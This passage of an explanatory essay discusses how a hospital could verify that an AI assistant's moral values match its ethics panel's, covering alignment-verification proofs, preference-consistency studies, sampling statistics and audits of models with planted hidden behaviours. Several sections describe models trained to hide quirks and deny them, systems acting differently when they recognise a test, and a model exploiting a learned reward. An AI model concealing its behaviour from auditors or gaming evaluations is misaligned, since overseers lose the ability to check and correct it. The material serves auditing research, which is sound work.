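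How far the panel should move depends on how reliable each side is. If the panel is right on 90% of such cases and the assistant on 80%, and their errors are independent, then the chance that the panel is right when they disagree is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%.

With an assistant that is right only 60% of the time, the figure is 86%. Restaurant bills have correct totals that anyone can check, but nobody has an agreed list of correct moral verdicts from which to work out these percentages. (People who doubt that moral questions have correct answers will reject the calculation altogether, though they may still want to know whether the panel would change its mind on reflection.)

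*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) examines how well models reason by revisiting MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which experts listed the points a good analysis should cover. Models' open-ended answers had scored only about 60% to 75% against these lists. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write the lists themselves, as the experts had. On 100 dilemmas, lists by three leading models captured 84% to 89% of the experts' content, and points found only in the models' lists outnumbered those found only in the experts' lists by more than two to one. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' points broke the benchmark's own rule against being too specific. After they had models rewrite those points, the average score for open-ended answers rose from 71% to 89%.

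These results are better evidence that models notice moral considerations than that they weigh them well. A very small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, captured 81% of the experts' content, so the test barely separates weak models from strong ones. Broader criteria are also easier to meet. Many of the models' extra points were about how to present an analysis, such as linking the reasoning to the conclusion, but the models also mentioned deception, dignity and shame more often than the experts did. Zhu and Lazar say that their method does not test whether a recommendation follows from the weighing, and that models may do worse in messier situations.

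The hospital therefore has good grounds to read the assistant's reasons carefully, but much weaker grounds to count its verdict as a vote. If the assistant points out that patients may refuse genetic tests once they learn that promises don't hold, the panel can check whether that happens and, if it does, revise its own view on that evidence. If the assistant gives no reason that the panel hasn't already considered, its disagreement alone should count for little, particularly if its verdicts change with wording or argument.

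The two views also concern different questions, so the panel can have the authority to decide while admitting that it may be wrong. It can also defer action if a delay does little harm. The sister's cancer is probably years away, so the clinician has time to talk to the patient again and consult an ethics committee. In the threat case, someone could die tonight, so the hospital has to act on the panel's verdict. But while the letter stays unsent, the hospital is doing what the assistant recommended, so the panel should set a date for its decision and ask how soon the sister needs to be screened.

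## When a finite test can prove agreement

Failing to find a disagreement doesn't normally prove that none exists. But *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider, Dragan and Niekum, 2021) sets out some strict conditions under which a short test can prove agreement. The paper compares this to a driving test. The goal is for a person to ask an agent a few questions and conclude from the answers that its values match the person's, even in situations that the test left out.

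### Rewards, features and rational agents

The proof uses a simple model from reinforcement learning. Each party has a *reward function*, a rule that gives every situation a number for how good it is. The number depends on *features*, which are measurable aspects of the situation, such as how many relatives get screened for a disease. In a linear reward function, each feature *f* has a fixed weight *w*, and the reward is the sum

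*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …

A *rational* agent always chooses the action with the highest expected total reward over time. Brown and colleagues assume that the agent is rational and uses the same features as the overseer, so their values can differ only in a few numbers, the weights on those features.

They define alignment by what the agent achieves. Let *V*(*s*) be the highest total reward that anyone could expect from starting situation *s*, and *A*(*s*) the total that the agent's behaviour would produce, both measured by the overseer's reward function. The agent is *ε-aligned* if

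*V*(*s*) − *A*(*s*) ≤ ε for every *s*.

When ε is 0, the alignment is exact. An exactly aligned agent can still have different weights from the overseer's, as long as the difference never leads it to a worse action. The *aligned reward polytope* is the set of all weights that guarantee this: whatever is best by those weights is also best by the overseer's. (A polytope is a shape with flat sides.)

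### Two questions about letters

Suppose the hospital's panel gives a weight of 3 to each relative screened and a weight of 1 to each patient's confidence kept, so one screened relative is worth three kept confidences. The investigators know these weights but not the assistant's.

Each test question asks which of two policies is better. Subtracting the second policy's features from the first's gives a feature difference (*d*₁, *d*₂), and an agent prefers the first policy if *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ is positive. The test has two questions:

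1. The difference is (1, −2). The first policy gets one more relative screened but breaks two more confidences. The panel prefers it, because 3 − 2 = 1. The assistant agrees only if *w*₁ is more than twice *w*₂.
2. The difference is (−1, 4). The first policy keeps four more confidences but gets one fewer relative screened. The panel prefers it, because −3 + 4 = 1. The assistant agrees only if *w*₁ is less than four times *w*₂.

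On a graph with *w*₁ on one axis and *w*₂ on the other, every possible assistant is a point. Each question draws a straight line through the origin, and the panel's answer rules out the points on one side. The two questions leave a wedge of points where the ratio of *w*₁ to *w*₂ is between 2 and 4. With more than two features, the line becomes a flat surface, and each side is called a half-space.

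The panel accepts breaking *r* confidences for each relative screened if *r* is below 3. An assistant that passed the test has its own limit somewhere between 2 and 4, so both accept every trade-off at a rate of 2 or less and refuse every one at a rate of 4 or more. This holds for one letter or a million, although the test included neither. If the hospital never faces a rate between 2 and 4, the two questions are enough to prove that the assistant and the panel agree exactly.

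If it does face such rates, the verdicts can differ. An assistant with a ratio of 2.2 would refuse to break five confidences to get two relatives screened, while the panel would accept. But in a decision about a single relative, a mistake by an assistant that passed loses the panel less than 1 point, a third of the value of the screening, so the test proves ε-alignment with an ε of 1. Questions at rates of 2.9 and 3.1 would lower ε to 0.1. However, the panel would find the two options in those questions nearly equal, so its members could easily give different answers a week later.

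Many questions are redundant because the answers to other questions already settle them. For example, any assistant that passes these two would also agree to break one confidence to get one relative screened. In an environment with a finite number of choices, investigators can reduce a long list of situations to a short test by turning each choice into a half-space and discarding the ones that the others imply.

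### A feature that the questions leave out

Suppose the assistant also gives weight to avoiding lawsuits, which the panel ignores. Its weights are 3 for each relative screened, 1 for each confidence kept and 5 for each lawsuit avoided. In each question, the two policies lead to the same number of lawsuits, so the feature differences are (1, −2, 0) and (−1, 4, 0). The third weight is multiplied by zero both times, so the assistant passes whether that weight is 5 or 5,000.

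A clinician then asks about a letter that would get one relative screened and break no confidences but would lead to a lawsuit. The panel values the letter at 3 and approves it, while the assistant values it at 3 − 5 = −2 and objects.

Two more questions, with differences of (1, 0, −10) and (1, 0, 10), would catch this. Only an assistant that cares less about ten lawsuits than about one screening can agree with the panel on both. In general, a test with fewer questions than features will miss some change in the weights, so the hospital's eight factors would need at least eight questions.

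The investigators can add these questions only if they have thought of lawsuits. A short test can replace a long list of combinations, but it can't supply factors that the investigators left out.

### What the tester needs to see

Brown and colleagues prove in their first theorem that any one of four kinds of access to a rational agent is enough for efficient exact verification, provided the agent shares the overseer's linear features.

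| What the tester can query | How it works in the two-feature example |
|---|---|
| The weights | Read them and check that the ratio leads to the right choices |
| The reward for particular situations | Learn the reward for one screening and for one kept confidence, which gives both weights |
| The long-run value of situations and actions | Subtract the value of whatever comes next to recover each reward, then find the weights |
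| Preferences between courses of action | Ask the two questions above |

For a language model, preferences are the practical option. A model will rate a situation if asked, but the rating is another answer and not a reading from an internal reward function, which the model may not have.

Brown and colleagues point out that action queries alone cannot give exact verification, because they show only what an agent does in a given situation, not what it would do if the trade-off were different. For example, if the only tested situations involve breaking either one confidence or ten to get a relative screened, assistants with ratios of 2.2 and 3 act identically. Brown and colleagues therefore also tried heuristics that need few queries but give no guarantee, such as testing the agent in critical states, where a wrong action is especially harmful.

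The second theorem covers an infinite family of environments that share the same situations and rewards but can differ in what actions are available and where those actions lead. Two queries are enough to establish ε-alignment across the entire family.

In a simplified example, the best situation is worth 1, the worst is worth 0, and the overseer values a third at 0.6. The tester builds an environment where the agent can stay in that third situation or take a gamble with a 55% chance of the best one and a 45% chance of the worst. In a second environment, the chance of the best is 65%. An agent that declines the gamble in the first environment and takes it in the second must value the situation at between 0.55 and 0.65. Each environment can include a different gamble for every situation, so two environments are enough to check them all.

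The test needs few queries because each one shows what the agent would do in every situation in an environment. With 1,000 situations, two queries reveal 2,000 choices. The tester must also be able to build any environment. The hospital can write whatever scenarios it likes, but it can't be sure the assistant believes the stated odds, and it has no complete list of situations.

### From simulators to people

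Brown and colleagues tried their tests in gridworlds (simple simulated worlds made of squares) and in a driving simulator. In the driving experiment, one test achieved perfect accuracy with six questions, so the method can work with very few questions when its assumptions roughly hold.

They also ran a pilot with real people's preferences, where accuracy reached 72%. People usually can't state their weights, so investigators have to infer them from earlier answers before writing the test. Any inconsistency in those answers shifts the boundaries that the test checks. The hospital would have this problem too, since its panel has never agreed on anything as definite as "3 to 1".

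### Whether both sides use the same features

Two parties can use different features without anyone noticing when the features usually occur together. Suppose the panel counts how often patients lose trust in the hospital, while the assistant counts how often the hospital discloses something. Every letter that upsets a patient changes both counts, so the two sides give the same answers. Their answers differ when a patient would never learn of the disclosure or would not mind it. If a test treated "confidences broken" as one shared feature, the two sides would interpret its questions differently.

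Investigators can't assume that a model sorts cases as people do. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) used short descriptions of wrongdoing that earlier researchers had assigned to moral principles such as loyalty and fairness. They note that they didn't establish whether the models would assign them the same way. A model that seems to rank loyalty low may be reacting to something else in those descriptions.

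### Whether values add up

A linear reward function gives a broken confidence the same weight whatever else is going on, the kind of assumption Kagan criticised. Overseers who object more strongly to each further breach also have nonlinear values, so a test that used only single letters would miss their disagreement with the assistant about large policies.

Investigators can partly fix this by adding features. If two factors interact, their product can be a feature with its own weight, and the same mathematics applies. Adding a product for every pair turns the hospital's eight factors into 36 features, so the test needs at least 36 questions. That is still manageable, but interactions among three or four factors would require many more.

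Weights can also change with the context. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's priorities as a graph. Each value or instruction is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if the model puts the first above the second when it has to choose. The arrows depend on the user, the earlier conversation, the date and information from the model's tools. For example, creativity might come before factual accuracy for a novelist, but a researcher would need accuracy to come first. Testing the model's priorities in one of these contexts would not establish its priorities in the other.

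Tang and colleagues offer a way to describe the problem but report no experiments. There is other evidence that context matters. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* compared ten models' priorities on an abstract questionnaire with their priorities in concrete conflicts. In the conflicts, the models generally gave less priority to values concerned with society as a whole and more to practical and personal ones. An assistant could therefore agree with the panel that confidentiality matters more than family welfare, yet still favour the family when it reads about a particular sister.

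A change in priorities isn't necessarily a fault, since the panel's priorities may change in the same way. But each relevant context needs its own test or its own features.

### Whether preferences are consistent

The priority graph can also contain a cycle. For example, a model might put honesty above kindness, kindness above loyalty, and loyalty above honesty. No set of weights can produce these choices, because the weight for honesty would have to be higher than itself. Preferences without such cycles are called *transitive*. If the model's preferences aren't transitive, its answers to a few questions don't determine its answers to the rest, and the proof fails.

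Wasson and colleagues tested this by asking five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, giving 21 pairs. The researchers repeated the pairs at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, which made 60 sets of choices across the five models. In 36 of those sets, the model's choices fitted some ranking of the seven principles, whereas coin flips would do so only about 0.24% of the time. But the preferences were often weak. In only eight sets did the model favour the higher-ranked principle with at least 90% probability on every pair, and six of those sets came from GPT-5.2.

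The rankings were also unstable. Swapping which wrong came first changed the ranking, or which choices violated a ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

Averaging hid all this. When Wasson and colleagues combined each model's answers, four of the five seemed to have nearly the same ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For three of the four, the combined ranking matched the ranking from none of the individual sets. A hospital that averaged its assistant's answers before checking for consistency could verify values the assistant never shows in any single conversation.

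The study read each model's preference from the first word-fragment of its answer, before any reasoning, so reasoning models might do better. Other recent studies also found more consistency outside moral dilemmas:

- *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compared seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. Within each subject, a single ranking predicted choices that the researchers had held back, with an average accuracy of 94.4%. The models also passed checks for transitivity. (The paper goes on to report a gap between these rankings and how the models behave.)
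- *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested choices between investment portfolios. Transitivity ranged from 0.957 to a perfect 1. However, the models' relative preference for two portfolios could depend on which other portfolios were available, so answers about pairs may not carry over to longer lists of options.
- *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that cycles became rarer as capability rose across 20 models, with a correlation of −0.67 on one dataset. Part of the trend came from weaker models that favoured whichever option was in a certain position. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 on that dataset and only −0.25 on a second.

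Better models may therefore come closer to the rational agent in the proof, but a model with a low average error rate can still fail a test that allows no errors. Suppose an assistant's true values match the panel's, but its answers depart from those values at random on 5.6% of questions. It would get at least one answer wrong on a six-question test about 29% of the time.

Some inconsistency in a model's choices may come from switching between several rankings, each consistent on its own. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to choose between pairs of items. One task asked which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B preferred hitting a male athlete to hitting a male executive, and hitting the executive to hitting an old woman, but it strongly preferred hitting the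 old woman to hitting the athlete. Noise around a single ranking couldn't explain the models' preference cycles, even when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options fixed.

A statistical model that used several rankings often predicted the choices better. On the car dilemmas, one ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices, while GPT-OSS 20B's required the equivalent of almost four. These rankings don't always reflect different values. It took nearly five to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers about which American cities have more people, even though that question has only one correct ranking.

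The two-question test can give the wrong result when an assistant's rankings are mixed. Suppose the assistant weighs screening and confidences at 3 to 1 in 70% of its answers and at 1 to 1 in the other 30%. It always gets the second question right and gets the first right 70% of the time, so it will probably pass. Asking the first question ten times would reduce its chance of getting it right every time to about 3%. Repetition won't help if the assistant switches according to context, for example using the 1 to 1 weights only for psychiatric patients.

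The hospital can check for inconsistency by including some questions that are unnecessary in theory. For example, a rational assistant that will break two confidences to get a relative screened will also break one. If the assistant passes the two-confidence question but fails the one-confidence question, its answers don't come from one fixed set of linear weights, so the pass doesn't prove that it would answer the other questions correctly.

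### Whether answers are truthful

The answers must also reflect the values the system acts on. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that no finite set of observed behaviours can single out a system's values if the system may act differently when it recognises a test.

### Later approaches

Researchers have since developed methods that give up the exact proof but can handle some of these problems. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to language models. The method uses a model's internal representation of a text as the features, so nobody has to list them by hand. It compares replies from an ordinary model with replies from a version trained to be less toxic, and infers which weights could explain the difference. Many sets of weights fit, so the method assigns each set a probability instead of choosing one.

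The distribution narrowed over five rounds of evidence. The researchers also used the estimated weights as a reward to train the original model. When they used the first round's estimate, the model learned to exploit the reward by writing repetitive text that wandered off topic and ended abruptly. Training on estimates from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. Weights that fit a small amount of evidence can therefore be a bad guide to what to do next, just as the two-question test allowed any weight for lawsuits.

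The method still depends on the quality of the features and assumes linear rewards, which Bou and colleagues call restrictive for complex behaviour. They tested models with up to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The method worked well for toxicity, where a classifier supplied the true reward. For helpfulness, a vaguer goal, the inferred reward gave the better reply a higher score in only about 73% of pairs.

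Others replace pass or fail with a score. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes a measure of how well a reward function matches a person's preferences, from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). If there are no ties, the score is the number of matches minus the number of mismatches, divided by the total. A reward function that matches the panel on 17 of 20 questions scores (17 − 3)/20 = 0.7. A reward function can therefore score well despite an occasional mismatch, but even a score of 1 shows agreement only on those 20 questions.

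Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, replace the proof with a statistical guarantee. They describe what people want as a large population of separate requirements, each with its own cases, measure of failure and pass mark. Investigators test the system on requirements drawn at random and estimate how well it meets the rest. Because every requirement has its own pass mark, excellent advice about ordinary letters can't make up for bad advice in an epidemic. The guarantee doesn't assume that the system has linear or consistent values. But it applies only to the population the investigators drew from, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that faithfully capture people's intentions. If no requirement in the hospital's population involved lawsuits, the assistant that cared about them could pass this test too.

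## What it means when a search finds nothing

Suppose the hospital corrects its assistant after the genetic case, tests the new version and finds no value disagreements. Unless the strict conditions for a proof hold, this could mean that disagreements are rare or absent, or that the test was bad at finding them. What the hospital can conclude depends on how it chose the cases. Finding no disagreements in a random sample puts an upper limit on how often the assistant and the panel plausibly disagree. Finding none in an adversarial search doesn't limit the rate, but it can be evidence that no disagreement exists.

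### A random sample with no disagreements

Surgeons have the same problem when an operation has had no complications so far. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand addressed it in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Their answer, the rule of three, takes only a few lines to derive.

Let *p* be the share of all queries on which the assistant and the panel disagree. A random query shows no disagreement with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent queries are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that would still give a clean sample 5% of the time, set

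(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For 300 clean queries, the approximate limit is 1% and the exact limit is 0.99%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients.

The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above 1%, fewer than 5% of such samples would be clean. It doesn't mean that the rate is probably close to 1%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, published in *The American Statistician* in 2002, warns that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations. A hospital that expects 10,000 queries a year and uses the 1% limit will plan for 100 disagreements. If it instead assumes at the start that every rate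 is equally likely, its average estimate after 300 clean queries is 1/302, or 33 disagreements a year. Another common starting assumption, which favours rates near 0% and 100%, gives 17. Since these supposedly neutral assumptions give different answers, the paper recommends using real information, such as how often the previous version of the assistant disagreed with the panel.

The limit also holds only if the investigators would have noticed a disagreement. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007) advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no harm to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. If the panel judges all 300 queries, the hospital can use the 1% limit. If a surrogate screens them and detects only 60% of real disagreements, the limit rises to about 1.7%.

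Finally, the limit covers only the kind of query the hospital sampled. If none of last year's queries were about epidemics, the assistant could be wrong about every epidemic and still produce a clean sample. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real questions to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. Kaur points out that the comparison doesn't measure how well the test prompts represent real attacks, for which no large public collection exists.

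### When cases resemble one another

The rule of three assumes that cases are independent, but a generator often produces many variations on one idea. Ten letters, each about a different hereditary cancer, may all test the same attitude to promises. If the assistant agrees with the panel on one of them, it will probably agree on the rest, so the other nine provide less evidence than nine independent cases would.

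Statisticians often correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of cases in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. Families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 give 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 300 cases then carry about as much information as 300/1.9 = 158 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a limit of 1.9% instead of 1%.

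Kaur notes that this correction is only an approximation. A beta-binomial model, which lets the rate of disagreement vary from family to family, is more accurate. For 30 clean families of ten with the same correlation, it gives a limit of 1.4%. If every family always gave ten identical results, the hospital would have only 30 independent cases and a limit of 9.5%.

The hospital can't estimate *ρ* from a clean sample, because the sample contains no disagreements. It would have to use other data, such as the size of the gaps in graded ratings or the results for an earlier version of the assistant.

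Repeating a case doesn't create a new one either. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in all, and reported that four of the prompts drew a harmful response. It did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can work out the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is what matters to users. If the hospital asks its assistant about each of 300 cases 20 times, it should still report 300 cases.

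### What a failed search is worth

The cases in an adversarial search are chosen because they look likely to cause trouble, so the rule of three doesn't apply to the results. The hospital can instead ask how likely the search was to find nothing if the assistant has a value disagreement with the panel, and how likely if it doesn't.

Let *q*₁ be the probability that the search reports a disagreement when there is one, and *q*₀ the probability that it reports one when there isn't. A search that reports nothing multiplies the odds that a disagreement exists by the likelihood ratio

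(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀).

Kaur compares two kinds of search using made-up rates. Both find 90% of real disagreements, but when there is no disagreement, one raises a false alarm 10% of the time and the other 85%. If the more reliable search finds nothing, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds of a disagreement fall by a factor of nine. For the other, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, so the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5. That search usually reports something whether or not there is a disagreement, so finding nothing is nearly as unlikely when there isn't one as when there is.

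Kaur measures the evidence in bits, each of which halves the odds of a disagreement. The table also includes a search that never raises a false alarm but misses most disagreements. The last column applies if the hospital initially thought a disagreement was as likely as not.

| Finds a real disagreement | Raises a false alarm | Independent campaigns | Odds fall by a factor of | Bits | Remaining chance of a disagreement |
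|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 | 3.17 | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 1.5 | 0.58 | 40% |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 | 2.92 | 12% |
| 30% | 0% | 1 | 1.4 | 0.51 | 41% |

Five campaigns with the noisy search therefore provide slightly less evidence than one with the reliable search. A red team that advertises how often it breaks models has reported only *q*₁. Readers also need *q*₀ to interpret its failure to break a particular model.

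The calculation is elementary, as Kaur says, but it shows what the hospital has to measure and can also show when to stop searching. Suppose the hospital considers it 100 times worse to deploy an assistant with a serious disagreement than to delay a good one needlessly. It should deploy only once the odds of a serious disagreement are below 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, it would need three independent campaigns with the reliable search to find nothing, since two would reduce the odds only to 1 to 81.

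### Why a hundred probes can be one trial

An auditor who asks the assistant a hundred questions, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial. If the auditor starts with infectious diseases and never asks about promises, all hundred questions will miss a disagreement about promises. Treating each question as a separate trial with the reliable search's rates would give 317 bits, far more certainty than anyone could get from one conversation. Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour.

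To get a second trial, the hospital has to run the whole procedure again with a different operator or random seed, without passing on anything from the previous attempt. Even then, the campaigns may all miss the same disagreements. Suppose the surrogate makes the same mistake as the assistant on 20% of the disagreements that might exist, so no campaign can find them, and each campaign finds 95% of the rest, or 76% of the total. The chance that five campaigns all miss a disagreement is then just over 20%, whereas it would be less than 0.1% (0.24⁵) if they were independent. Assuming no false alarms, if all five find nothing, the first provides 2.1 bits of evidence against a disagreement and the other four together add less than 0.3. The hospital would do better to spend its money on a second surrogate than on a sixth campaign.

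### Planting disagreements to test the search

The hospital can estimate *q*₁ with positive controls: it plants known disagreements in copies of the assistant and records how often a blind search finds them. It could do so as follows:

1. A separate team retrains some copies to treat every promise as binding unless the harm is imminent. It retrains others to object to disclosure only if the patient has died, the clinician made a promise and nobody else knows of it. A third group receives harmless retraining, so that the searchers can't identify the planted copies by their having been retrained.
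2. The team checks each planted copy on pairs of cases that differ only in the relevant feature.
3. The searchers receive the copies in random order, without knowing what the team planted or how many copies have it. They use the same procedure and budget as in the real search.
4. The team counts the planted disagreements that the searchers found, and the false alarms from the harmless copies.

Both teams should agree beforehand on what counts as finding a disagreement. When Talaei and colleagues tested auditors on models with hidden preferences, they gave credit only if the final report named the specific preference, such as one for owls, and not if it just said that the model seemed biased. In the hospital case, a report that the model is "strict about privacy" should not count as finding an unusual attitude to promises.

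Suppose the searchers find the broad disagreement about promises in 18 of 20 copies and the narrow one about dead patients in 6 of 20, with false alarms in 2 of 20 harmless copies. A real search that finds nothing then divides the odds of a broad disagreement by nine, but lowers the odds of a narrow one by only about 22% (a ratio of 0.7/0.9). The hospital should report the two results separately, because an average would hide how poor the search is at finding narrow disagreements.

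Twenty copies also leave a lot of uncertainty. With 18 successes, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 68%, and with two false alarms, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 32%. If both were that bad, a search that found nothing would lower the odds of a broad disagreement by a factor of about two instead of nine.

### Results from planted behaviours

Gupta and colleagues used planted behaviours to check Bloom. They gave ten Claude models hidden instructions, each to adopt a different quirk, and ran 50 conversations with each of these models and with its ordinary version. The models that conducted and judged the conversations could not see the hidden instructions. Bloom's scores clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model displayed about as often as the instructed one.

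The researchers told Bloom which behaviour to look for each time, so nine out of ten shows that it can confirm a suspicion, not that it would find 90% of unknown disagreements. The result also depended on which model conducted the conversations. For one quirk, growing more and more peppy, GPT-5 produced a difference of only about one point between the two versions, while the other models produced about six. The self-promotion result is also a reason to be careful with the harmless copies, because if the original assistant already disagrees with the panel, some of the apparent false alarms will be real disagreements.

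In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test on 56 models with 14 planted behaviours. Several of these resemble differences in values, such as withholding information from users who might harm animals, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An investigator agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

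The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation and 58.0% using the best tool. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in only 22.2% of attempts on the hardest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confessing. At these rates, even if a search never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. It would lower the odds of one by a factor of 1.6 with conversation alone, 2.4 with the best tool and 1.3 for the hardest models.

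Success also depended on which behaviour the investigator was looking for. Ordinary conversation revealed the concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but it rarely revealed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Extra evidence sometimes made the investigator less successful. When it could read summaries of Petri conversations, it found the concern for animals in only 37 of 64 attempts, partly because it relied on the summaries and asked fewer questions of its own.

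The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model would probably do better. It also knew that every model had a planted behaviour and had to make a guess each time, so the experiment provides no false alarm rate. False alarms can be common. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a blind exercise at the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors flagged all three harmless models as suspect.

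### Whether planted disagreements resemble natural ones

A positive control is useful only if planted disagreements are about as hard to find as natural ones, and there is reason to expect planted ones to be easier. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training a model on a narrow topic leaves signs of that topic in the model's internal activity, even when it reads unrelated text. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit than models whose behaviour emerged more diffusely.

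The tool that exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers worked by having the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training examples were full of such users. An assistant that picked up an unusual view of promises from millions of ordinary documents would have no such examples to reveal, so the tool could miss that view.

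*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model affects how easily it can be detected. The researchers used seven training methods to give small models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The success of tools that read a model's internal activity still varied widely with the training method. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into the model's original training data, often produced the models that were hardest to read. Copying a quirk into a fresh model by training it on another model's output usually made the quirk even harder to detect.

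Planting can also make detection unrealistically hard. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models that hid a rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models' scores for general conversation had fallen to 86% of the original model's. Some models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and gave no reasons when asked, so investigators lost an obvious source of clues. When the researchers retrained the models by a gentler method, one tool for reading internal activity was better at recovering the hidden rules in the models whose abilities had improved most.

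Success on planted disagreements could therefore be higher or lower than on natural ones. Szablewski's team and Wang's team drew much of their evidence from tools that read internal activity, so their results may not apply exactly to a search that compares verdicts. Still, the hospital should plant disagreements in several ways and rely on the lowest success rate. To keep the planted models realistic, it could use Wang and colleagues' method of averaging the retrained model's weights with the original's, which weakens the planted behaviour but restores much of the lost ability. Wang's team also trained medical models with biases that a hospital might worry about, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women and prescribing lower doses to Asian patients.

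The hospital may also have better controls already. If it kept the version of the assistant that objected to the letter in the genetic case, it can give that version to searchers who have never heard of the case. Nobody planted that disagreement, but an earlier search found it, so it may be easier to find than the disagreements that remain.

### Forecasting from near misses

An assistant that never gives the wrong verdict in a test may still have had a small chance of doing so. If it correctly approves a letter in 99 of 100 conversations, a single conversation will probably show agreement, but 100 can reveal the small chance of disagreement. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such chances to predict what will happen across many more queries than anyone has tested.

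The researchers call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*, *p*. They estimate *p* for every test query and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory suggests that such a line will often continue beyond the data. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the Gumbel distribution, which has this kind of tail.

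The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln *p* for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 cases that the panel clearly considers permissible, and the assistant objects to the worst case 1% of the time and to the tenth worst 0.1% of the time. Then −ln *p* is 4.6 for the worst case and 6.9 for the tenth worst, so the divisor is 1.5. The table continues the pattern.

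| Number of cases | −ln *p* for the worst case | Chance that the assistant objects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The average error across all sizes was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were large. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

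Forecasts of how often models would choose options such as seeking power in multiple-choice questions had an average error of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points when no test query had produced the unwanted choice more than half the time, which is when a forecast is most useful.

A factor of ten in either direction is a wide margin for a hospital. With 13% in the table, the assistant could object 1.3% of the time or every time. The method also assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distribution changes, and they point out that attackers adapt and that users find new purposes for a model.

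The method also assumes that the worst cases lie on a smooth curve, which may not hold for value disagreements. If the assistant objects whenever a patient has died and never otherwise, a sample with no patient deaths will contain no near misses, and the forecast will be falsely reassuring. The method should work better for disagreements that grow gradually, such as an objection that strengthens as the harm becomes more remote.

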